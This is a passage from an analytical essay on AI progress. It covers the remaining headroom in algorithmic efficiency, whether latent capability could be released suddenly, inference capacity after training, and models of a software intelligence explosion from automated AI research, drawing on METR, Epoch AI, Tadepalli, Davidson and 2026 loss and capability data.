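| Phi-4, December 2024 | 57.5% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 54% | 6 months |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B, July 2025 | 74% | o1, December 2024 | 75% | 7 months |

Phi-3 Medium has 14 billion parameters. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 is 1.8 trillion, about 130 times as many.

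The pattern continued in 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5 27B scored 42 on the company's Intelligence Index, the same as GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting. GPT-5 had come out eight months earlier and does better when it reasons for longer, so the small model was more than eight months behind the best available system. By Epoch AI's measure, downloadable models of any size were four months behind closed ones on average in early 2026, so restricting the size seems to add several months to the lag.

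The 27 billion parameters of Qwen3.5 27B take up 13.5 gigabytes at four bits each, so the model fits on an RTX 4090. That card went on sale in October 2022, before GPT-4 was released. Storing the parameters at four bits may lower the model's score somewhat. Even so, the card's first owners had hardware that could run a model that scores close to GPT-5 on this index, much as the owners of a 486 had a machine that could play chess at Kasparov's level. They could not have trained the model on an RTX 4090, since training takes a large cluster and often distillation from a bigger model.

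Small models still recall fewer facts than larger ones. On a test of factual recall and the avoidance of invented answers, Qwen3.5 27B scored −42 and Google's similarly sized Gemma 4 31B scored −45, compared with −10 for GPT-5. A version of Qwen3.5 with 397 billion parameters scored −30. Artificial Analysis concludes that extra reasoning alone cannot close this gap, because recall improves with size. A model that can search documents needs to remember fewer facts, but without search, poor recall limits a model's performance even if its reasoning improves.

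Some of the improvement also requires more computing time. Qwen3.5 27B generated 98 million tokens to score 42, and 25 million to score 37 with its reasoning switched off. Epoch AI adds that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer. Still, the improvement extends beyond exam questions. On Artificial Analysis' index of longer tasks that a model carries out as an agent, Qwen3.5 27B beat GPT-5 at the medium setting by 55 to 46.

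### Low-compute AI or diminishing gains

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes expects little further gain in the efficiency of language models but a very large gain from a different kind of AI. He describes an old disagreement over whether researchers working on a machine learning method soon come close to its most efficient version, or whether thousands of person-years of small improvements add up to orders of magnitude. He leans toward the first view because he estimates that past gains from learning algorithms, apart from the transformer, were small.

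The large gain would come from a new learning algorithm. The human cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units with a broadly similar structure, and it learns vision, language, movement and science. Byrnes infers in *Foom & Doom 1* that the cortex runs one fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has discovered. He guesses that an AI built on such an algorithm could reach human level with a thousandth of the training compute that language models used in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so such a system would need about 2 × 10^22. Ten H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could supply that in about two months.

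Critics ask why nobody has found the algorithm if it is so valuable. Byrnes answers that simple ideas, such as putting wheels on suitcases, sometimes go unnoticed for years. His example shows that such delays happen, but it is no evidence that one is happening here. He also assumes that language models lack something essential, and in 2025 he pointed out that they could not found and run a large company by themselves. Language models' later successes, including the port of a 500,000-line program in under two weeks that Genewein and colleagues mention, weaken that premise, but they do not show how much computing a brain-like design would need.

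Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. He accepts that a much more efficient method may exist but expects people to reach it through a series of worse versions. An early version might need 1,000 times the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime to match top experts, and reducing that to the brain's level would take much more work. He cites language models as a precedent, because their core ideas would fit in a 30-page guide but took years of research to develop.

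Greenblatt also expects each gain in efficiency to produce a modest gain in ability. He estimates that ten times as much compute raised a Go program by two to four standard deviations of human skill. For AI systems at the level of top human experts, he expects the same increase to add about 1.2 standard deviations. A thousandfold gain in algorithmic efficiency would then add about 3.6, a large but limited improvement.

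### A range in orders of magnitude

The most generous estimate comes from what Forethought calls a rough research note. Forethought assumes that a future model called GPT-6 will take 10^29 FLOP to train, five orders of magnitude more than human learning takes. If each operation in the model is as useful as one in the brain, software could improve by at least five orders of magnitude before matching the brain's efficiency.

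Forethought then adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for improving on the brain. People spend little of their time on focused study, and their lives are too short to fully train a brain of that size. Evolution searched blindly and was limited to living cells. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

The starting point now looks too high. Starting from 10^26 FLOP, as for the recent Claude models, reduces the distance to the brain from five orders of magnitude to two, and the total to between 6 and 12 orders of magnitude. The allowance for improving on the brain is mostly informed guesswork. Byrnes, who is optimistic about efficiency, thinks dropping abilities an AI does not need, such as smell, would save only about a factor of two, though he allows for a larger, uncertain gain from a design better suited to science.

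The table starts from a model trained with 10^26 FLOP and shows how much compute the best possible software would need for the same capability.

| Assumption | Compute needed (FLOP) | Remaining gain (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| Only threefold engineering gains remain | 3 × 10^25 | 0.5 |
| Software can equal a brain that runs at 10^15 FLOP per second | 10^24 | 2 |
| Byrnes's low-compute AI is possible | 2 × 10^22 | 3.7 |
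| Software can beat the brain by Forethought's lower allowance | 10^20 | 6 |
| Software can beat the brain by Forethought's upper allowance | 10^14 | 12 |

The low end is right only if today's learning algorithms and data are already about as good as possible. That is hard to believe while small models are still catching up with much larger ones within a year. At the high end, a single H100 could train a leading model in a tenth of a second. Training on ten billion tokens in that time would leave only 10,000 operations per token. This would break no known law, but no existing system suggests that it is possible.

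The best-supported estimate of the remaining improvement is two to four orders of magnitude. The lower figure assumes that software can become as efficient as the brain, using Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computation. The upper figure assumes either that the brain's computation is at the bottom of his range or that Byrnes is right about a new kind of AI. Extending the trend of three- to sixfold improvement a year for five years gives similar numbers, but this forecasts how fast algorithms will improve rather than how much they can, and the agreement could be chance.

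On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, each order of magnitude of training compute adds about 0.39 points, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 points apart. If that relationship holds, improving algorithmic efficiency by two to four orders of magnitude would raise the score of the best model a given cluster can train by 0.7 to 1.5 times that gap. The full 12 orders would raise it by more than four times the gap.

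## Whether latent capability could be released suddenly

An overhang of a given size could disappear slowly or quickly. Suppose better software could still make existing chips a thousand times more efficient, the middle of the range of two to four orders of magnitude. If efficiency tripled each year, researchers would need more than six years to find the whole gain. If a single discovery supplied it, the gain could arrive in the time it takes to train one model. The owner of the chips would end up with the same capability either way, but everyone else would have much less time to prepare in the second case.

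Latent capability can be released suddenly only if most of the gain comes in one or a few steps. The new method also has to work on chips that people already own, and it must not depend on data or experiments that take years.

### Large gains in few steps

AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in 37 technological trends and summarized the results in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020). It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a record was rising by 2 units a year and then jumped to 72 when the trend would have put it at 52, the extra 20 units counted as a ten-year discontinuity.

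In the study, ten events clearly put a trend more than 100 years ahead of its earlier pace, and five more put one 10 to 100 years ahead. Another 48 departed from the trend by at least ten years, but the earlier data were too unclear to show whether this was remarkable. People had suggested many of the trends because they suspected a jump, so the study probably makes jumps look more common than they are.

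Nuclear weapons produced one of the largest jumps, equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate in the energy released per unit weight of explosive. In 1987 a new ceramic superconductor put the record for the highest working temperature about 140 years ahead of the earlier trend. Other jumps, such as the one in ship size in 1858, came from a decision to build something much bigger.

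The AI trends in the study were smoother. Computer chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 never jumped by as much as ten years of progress at once, and the most notable jump, in 2008, was equal to four years. The jump from AlexNet's 2012 result was also less than ten years, though there were only two years of earlier contest data to compare it with.

Single inventions in language models have produced gains of about tenfold at most on the usual measures. The transformer produced a gain of about sevenfold on average, reasoning models about tenfold on tests of science and mathematics, and Brunborg's lookup table sixfold in the nanoGPT speedrun. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, a tenfold gain in training efficiency equals a little over a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. That jump would be noticeable but would leave most of a thousandfold overhang in place.

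Gains that grow with scale may be an exception. Experiments by Gundlach's team imply that the transformer's advantage over older networks is a factor of thousands for the largest recent training runs. Nobody gained that much at once, because training runs were far smaller when the transformer appeared in 2017, and its advantage grew along with them. If an improvement that grew as steeply with scale were discovered today, the large clusters would already exist. Its inventors would probably still test it on small runs first, where it would look unimpressive, and then scale it up in stages. But those stages could take months instead of the eight years that the growth of computing power required, so the gradual gains of the past are weaker evidence against a sudden release than they seem.

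### Moving a new method to existing chips

The two factoring records of 2026 were set 16 days apart, and neither Lu nor Weis had to train anything. The records show how fast a known method can spread when the hardware is already available.

Improvements in how a finished network runs can spread quickly, since a company can install them like any other software update. A better training method takes longer because someone has to train a new model with it. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, according to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a series of comments on the forum LessWrong.

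Because some methods help only in large training runs, a sudden release could be confined to the few companies with the largest clusters.

The need for data and experiments slows progress more. In Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), the larger saving came from newer training text, which took years to collect and filter, though anyone who obtains a finished collection can use it immediately. Experiments can also take years, as the two-year wait for the Chinchilla correction showed.

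Capability can also jump after a company delays using better algorithms. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe a company that keeps discovering better algorithms but doesn't use them in its largest models. When it starts using them, its models' capability can grow very quickly until it is back near the original trend. If algorithms improve threefold a year, two years of unused discoveries would produce a ninefold gain in the next training run. Outsiders would see a sudden jump even though research had not sped up.

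### How many copies the same chips could run

Chips that have just trained a model can run many copies of it. This part of a sudden release needs no further discovery, and its size is easy to estimate. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Running the finished network takes about 2 × N operations per token. The compute that trained the model could therefore process

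6 × N × D / (2 × N) = 3 × D tokens

In the time it took to train a model, the same cluster can process three times as many tokens as the model was trained on, regardless of the network's size.

Vladimir Nesov, in a reply to backslashN, guesses that some of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models have about 450 billion active parameters (those used for each token) and were trained on 60 tokens per active parameter. Training would then have used 27 trillion tokens and 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The same compute could run the trained model on 81 trillion tokens. Over a three-month training run, that is about 10 million tokens per second, enough for 200,000 copies at 50 tokens per second each.

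The practical number of copies is smaller because a network that writes one token at a time often leaves a chip's arithmetic circuits idle while data loads from memory, and each copy needs memory for the text it is working on. If the chips were a tenth as efficient at generating text as at training, the cluster would run about 20,000 copies.

The number of copies grows more slowly than training compute. At 60 tokens per parameter, the number of training tokens, D, equals √(10 × C), where C is the training compute. A run with 100 times as much compute would therefore use ten times as many tokens. If it trained for the same length of time, its cluster would be 100 times as large but could run only ten times as many copies. Algorithms that reduce the compute needed to run the network can raise the number of copies without more chips.

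Extra copies help most with work that divides into independent parts, such as answering many customers or searching a large program for bugs. They also help with hard problems whose solutions are easy to check. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success, and 300 have a 95% chance. But copies of one network tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts are not fully independent. More copies will not help if the model cannot solve the problem at all, and they will not shorten a three-month experiment or a chain of steps that each depend on the last.

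Shulman and Sandberg imagined the first human-level AI arriving when plenty of spare hardware was available. Today's chips are already busy running earlier models, so a new model mostly replaces copies of an old one. A company could make that switch within days, but the effect would depend on how much better the new model was, because the company would be upgrading its existing AI workers rather than adding 200,000 where there had been none.

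### OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026

OpenAI's models seem to have made a jump of this kind in 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026), published in November by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the pretraining loss of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, to support a proposal for shared limits based on loss. The test text came from OpenAI's own code.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The typical probability of the correct token rose by about 2% a year at the earlier rate and by about 17% a year at the later rate. On the fitted lines, the loss fell more in the six months after the break than in the three years before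 it. The fit leaves out an unreleased internal model, whose loss is even lower.

After six months at the new rate, the loss was about three years ahead of the old trend. That is well short of AI Impacts' ten-year minimum, and the improvement was spread across several models.

Some of the break may come from how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for the new way of dividing text into tokens that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction the earlier line would look flatter than it should. OpenAI also acknowledges that the test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

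Another objection is that newer models train on more code and so do better on a test made of code. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) compared losses on code, web pages and other text for 19 models with downloadable weights. The losses on the different kinds of text were closely correlated, which suggests that the choice of text matters little.

The choice of models matters more. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from February 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, which came out in 2026. OpenAI could therefore reach that level a year earlier, at a high cost. Part of the steep decline comes from smaller or cheaper models matching GPT-4.5, and only the models after GPT-5.5 had a clearly lower loss.

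### A backlog or faster research

METR describes the change as an acceleration and represents it with two lines, as a lasting change in the rate of progress. gw thinks the default explanation should be a backlog of unused improvements, and criticizes METR for not discussing it. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding improvements and its stock of chips grew. It then solved the pretraining problem and used the accumulated improvements and chips all at once. Part of the evidence is a remark by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, that a model code-named Spud brought together two years of research. Spud appeared around March 2026, close to the break in METR's graph.

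Ordinary rates of progress could produce a large backlog. If algorithms improve threefold a year and the compute in the largest runs grows 4.2-fold a year, effective compute grows about 160-fold in two years. The five or six months that gw estimates between Spud and GPT-6.2 would also leave time for another large training run.

The timing makes this a good explanation for why the decline started, but it explains less well why the decline lasts, because a backlog eventually runs out. Fitting two lines to 13 points cannot settle the question, since a few large drops close together look much like a steeper slope. The points may also not be independent. Nesov thinks OpenAI and Anthropic both continue training existing networks, in which case several points could be stages of the same network.

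Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. If the recent models lie on the same curve as the older ones, OpenAI reached the lower losses by using more compute. If they lie below it, better software or data also contributed. The graph would not show when researchers made the improvements, so OpenAI would also need to publish when it first tested each one and when it first used it in a large model. Discoveries spread evenly over 2024 and 2025 would support the backlog explanation, while a cluster in late 2025 and 2026 would support faster research. OpenAI could also train models of the same size with each quarter's methods, as Davidson proposed for separating software progress from growing budgets.

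Other companies' loss curves can also help, because a backlog at OpenAI would not explain a similar break at a competitor. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in December, and Nesov reads it as a sign that Claude Opus 5.5 benefited from new pretraining methods. He guesses that these methods became available in 2026 and multiply effective compute by about three. If he is right, at least part of the recent improvement was new and not limited to OpenAI.

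### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic reported a jump in capability in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company tracks its models with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 in February, and Mythos Preview scored about 161 two months later. At the earlier rate of 15.7 points a year, an eight-point gain would have taken about six months, so the model arrived about four months ahead of the trend.

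Anthropic's estimates of the new rate depend heavily on where the trend is assumed to break. Progress became 1.9 times as fast if the break is placed at Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times as fast if it is placed at Opus 4.6, the next model. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend, which suggests that some of the jump was specific to the larger Mythos model.

METR, with access to unreleased models, later examined Anthropic's progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR rejected the idea that Mythos was only a one-off jump. But *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's graph and finds that a jump followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also fits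 well. Starting the faster trend ten weeks later gives 1.69. dprkay does not rule out noise, because the error bars are wide.

METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI systems helping with research. But Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less than half to them after accounting for growth in the compute available for experiments.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of comments begun in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% increase in the growth of the best ECI score to April 2024. nostalgebraist attributes this increase to an acceleration at OpenAI, which then led the field. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024, but their progress roughly doubled in speed in late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, and the two accelerations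 do not combine into a fourfold speedup for the field. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's acceleration could likewise have come from large-scale reasoning training, which it adopted later than OpenAI.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports part of this account. On three of four measures, progress best fit a one-off jump when reasoning models appeared, followed by a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. The study's data predate Mythos Preview, so it cannot explain the later jump.

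nostalgebraist's objection is a good reason not to expect another doubling every year. It does not explain OpenAI's loss data, however, because pretraining loss measures a model before it receives any training in reasoning. gw's backlog, in turn, concerns OpenAI and does not explain Anthropic's scores. The two companies may simply have had unrelated bursts of progress within months of each other. A common cause, such as better AI assistance in research, would explain both more simply, but the published data do not establish one.

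### Jumps in loss, scores and real-world effects

A benchmark score can jump while pretraining loss stays the same. GPT-4o and o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, had similar losses but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results. Ivanov found more generally that, among models with the same loss, newer ones scored higher by 6.9 ECI points per year, about half the rate at which the best downloadable models were improving.

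The opposite happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke from its trend but ECI and METR's index did not. To explain the gap, METR has hypothesized that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A model with a much lower loss might, for example, gain less from writing out a long chain of reasoning. The scores may also have missed some of the improvement, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best models are becoming harder to test.

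Steady improvement can make scores jump on tasks with many steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time has a 0.6% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. At 99% per step the chance is 37%, and at 99.9% it is 90%. A benchmark made of such tasks would show almost no progress and then a rapid rise. Scores can also rise in some fields and not others. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of four measures. Those three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. The fourth, which allows only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

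Real-world effects depend on who can use a model, what it costs, and how quickly people change the way they work. Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public in April, so the jump in its score did not give most people a better model. Larsen and colleagues note that delays in deployment also build up unused capability. Lifting a restriction on access could have a sudden effect even if neither the loss nor any score had changed that month.

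Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, looked beyond benchmarks to revenue, researchers' productivity and the price of computing. Revenue at the leading companies seemed to be accelerating because of Anthropic, but Todd thought its growth might slow now that it had caught up with OpenAI. Computing prices might have been rising, as they would if better algorithms raised the value of each chip faster than factories could add chips. Measures of progress also differed in the older case of nuclear weapons, where AI Impacts found an enormous jump in energy per unit weight but no clear improvement in energy per dollar, at least at first.

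## Whether automated research could speed up on fixed hardware

If AI systems do the research, better algorithms give a laboratory more researchers as well as better models. Suppose a cluster can run 10,000 AI researchers. Software that halves the compute each one needs lets the same cluster run 20,000, all looking for further improvements. If this loop kept accelerating AI progress without more chips or human researchers, the result would be a software intelligence explosion. Much of the capability latent in existing hardware could then appear far sooner than past rates of progress suggest.

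Research gets harder over time, which works against the loop. Researchers can find each idea only once, and they tend to find the easy ones first, such as removing duplicate pages from training text. The 20,000 may make slower progress than the 10,000 did if the remaining ideas are more than twice as hard to find.

### The condition for acceleration

Economists who study innovation use an equation that includes both effects. With A for the quality of the software and R for research effort, it is

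dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, and it is lower when people working at the same time duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, C, then research effort is A × C, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains. Putting that into the equation and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

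(1/A) × dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises as software improves only if λ is greater than β. The ratio λ/β, usually called r, is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If r is above one, each doubling of effort more than doubles the amount of research the same chips can do, so progress accelerates.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses the same condition and assumes, based on recent estimates of training efficiency, that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The table shows how long a thousandfold gain, or ten doublings, would take from that starting point with β at 0.5.

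| r | First doubling (months) | Tenth doubling (months) | All ten (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.5 | 8.4 | 63 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 45 |
| 1.2 | 4.5 | 2.4 | 34 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 0.2 | 15 |

Crossing the threshold therefore makes little difference at first. With r at 1.2, the thousandfold gain still takes almost three years. With r at 2, the last doubling takes six days. The equation puts no limit on progress, but real software would improve more slowly as it approached the limits of the hardware. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) accounted for these limits and for the initial boost from automation. They estimated a 60% chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into one year.

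In this equation, better software increases only the amount of AI labor. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion and treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also make their successors more intelligent.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

The simple equation measures all research labor in one unit, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Under the equation, a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford.

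Tadepalli's own model divides research into tasks that complement one another, and AI can improve in two ways. Capability is the share of the tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the research output that a unit of compute supplies on those tasks. Doing the same task better counts as efficiency, which differs from the everyday meaning. When the level of technology rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by μ%. An explosion requires both of these returns to exceed one:

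return on efficiency = λη / β

return on capability = λμ / [(1 − σ) × β]

The return on efficiency is r in the simple equation, with η converting technology into AI labor. In the second formula, σ measures how far extra work on some tasks can make up for a shortage on others. σ is zero if extra work can't make up for a shortage at all, and Tadepalli uses 0.61.

However efficient AI becomes, the share of research tasks it can do limits how much it can speed up research. Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks with unlimited efficiency. The human researchers can then all move to the remaining 10% and do that work ten times as fast. Research as a whole speeds up at most tenfold if σ is zero, and at most about 370-fold if σ is 0.61. The limit rises only when AI learns to do more of the tasks.

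High capability cannot make up for low efficiency either. Suppose the chips can do the work of 1,000 researchers and the laboratory also employs 1,000 people. Even if AI learns to do every task, the chips and people together cannot do more than the work of 2,000 researchers, because the new abilities only spread the same compute over more tasks. If problems keep getting harder, a fixed research force will progress more and more slowly.

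### Why the simulations split almost evenly

Tadepalli estimated the return on efficiency by dividing the logarithms of two growth rates. Efficiency rose about 2.5-fold a year, the weighted average described earlier, and the staff of leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold. The return is therefore 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

The return on capability is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. This estimate uses METR's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to software. Tadepalli used the task lengths in METR's tests to convert a longer horizon into a share of research work, and estimated that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that humans still have to do.

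This conversion is fragile because it depends on the longest tasks, and METR has few of them. Only 15 of the tasks that people had completed under test conditions took more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5. Including all tasks over one hour would lower the return on capability to about 1.4. Setting σ to zero would have about the same effect, and both changes together would lower the return to about 0.5, well below the threshold.

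Tadepalli then drew 200,000 random combinations of the six inputs from their plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. The 49% reflects ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, which is too noisy to support a precise figure, so Tadepalli cautions against reading it as the probability of an explosion. It is a more robust finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, since efficiency had the lower return in 80% of draws.

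The rate of efficiency progress matters most in these simulations. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing the other five inputs would together remove 24%. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. For an explosion to occur, efficiency has to grow faster than research effort, which grows about 2.4-fold a year, a threshold in the middle of the published estimates of algorithmic gain. A gain of 1.3-fold a year, Byrnes's figure for learning algorithms, would imply a return of 0.3, and the sixfold gain that Ho and colleagues found for the most capable models would imply 2.1.

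Research effort is also uncertain, because the staff figures include employees who do no research. If the number of researchers grew more slowly than total staff, the true return would be higher than 1.07.

### Other estimates of the return

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reached a more confident conclusion in their 2025 report for Forethought, which argues that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. They start from complete automation, which Tadepalli's model cannot describe because it always leaves some tasks to humans. With no human tasks to slow progress, Tadepalli's second condition no longer applies, and a single return covers all software progress. Eth and Davidson measured training efficiency, while Tadepalli relied mainly on inference efficiency.

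Tadepalli compares the result with earlier estimates, including one for computer chess by Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) and two from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025).

| Estimate | Based on | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Mainly inference prices | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None given | 1–4 |
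| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |

Most of the central values are above one, but most of the ranges extend below it. All the estimates come from years when laboratories were buying more chips, which they would not be doing in a software explosion.

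### Experiments need chips

Researchers need compute to test their ideas. A laboratory that used all its chips to run a million AI researchers could not test their proposals. Tadepalli's model leaves out testing, because it uses compute only to run AI researchers.

A rough calculation shows how much the omission could matter. Tadepalli cites an estimate that compute makes up about two thirds of research spending. If labor and experiments contribute to progress in proportion to spending, doubling labor while experiments stay fixed multiplies research effort by only 2^(1/3), a 26% increase. The return would then have to exceed three, rather than one, for research to speed up. The measured return also falls, because past effort included rapidly growing compute. Tadepalli puts the growth rate of this broader measure of effort at 1.15, which lowers the return to 0.92 / 1.15 = 0.8.

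On those assumptions, an explosion looks unlikely. However, the fixed proportions are assumed for convenience. Better researchers might choose more informative experiments, or learn from small runs what now requires large ones.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labor can replace compute. If the two are good substitutes, the original condition applies, and a return above one is enough for an explosion. If they are poor substitutes, the fixed supply of compute eventually limits research however many AI researchers there are, and an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find over time. Whitfill and Wu think this implausible, because human researchers alone could then have caused an explosion.

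They looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and compute between 2014 and 2024, as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Their first model, which treats all research compute alike, gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, meaning that labor and compute are good substitutes. At that elasticity, a 10% rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads a company to use about 28% more compute per employee.

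The second model counts the experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest model. As models grew, each such experiment became more expensive, even though each operation became cheaper. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without extra experiments.

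The data cannot settle which model is right. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had only one report of how OpenAI divided its compute, from 2024, and assumed that every company had always used a third as much for research as for training. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and they admit that the second estimate could be badly wrong. Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments are the best way to get better evidence. One experiment could give similar teams the same AI assistance but different amounts of compute, and compare their progress.

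In August 2026, new security rules at OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models, and the GPUs assigned to one kind of training for them fell by 59% in a week. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that similar work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. This suggests that OpenAI's researchers had plenty of experiments waiting for chips, but it doesn't show how much progress more compute would have produced.

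### Scale-dependent gains

Growing compute budgets also inflate estimates of r, because some inventions, such as the transformer, save more compute in larger training runs. During a software explosion the chips would stay the same, so the gains from these inventions would be smaller and r would be lower.

Davidson accepts the argument but expects only a small correction to companies' own measurements. In his invented example, the fall from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold would reduce r by about 24%, which would take it from 1.3 to just under 1. A correction of this size would matter little if r were 3, but it could reverse the conclusion at the values in the table above.

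He is also guessing how companies measure their progress, and public estimates that span many years may need a larger correction. Tadepalli partly allows for this by including the 1.1-fold estimate for gains that do not depend on scale. Davidson wants companies to publish their gains at fixed compute so that outsiders can judge whether an explosion is likely.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best direct evidence comes from METR staff who worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use.

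The public evidence for METR's conclusion that progress had roughly doubled in speed is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. But much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and progress on less well-defined work may differ.

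Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR says that Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping competitors, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers therefore can't tell how METR judged the supply of compute for experiments, which is the main point in dispute.

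Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be helping if it has doubled the speed of progress. Progress comes from both better software and growing training compute, so software progress must have sped up by more than the total, perhaps threefold. If labor and experiments matter equally, tripling the speed of software progress without extra experiments requires nine times the labor. Cotra raises this to roughly ten because faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold boost. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material.

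Cotra warns that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In the same arithmetic, experiments hold research back so strongly that doubling overall progress takes ten times as much labor. If labor counts for only half of research effort, an explosion requires a return above two, and most central estimates are lower.

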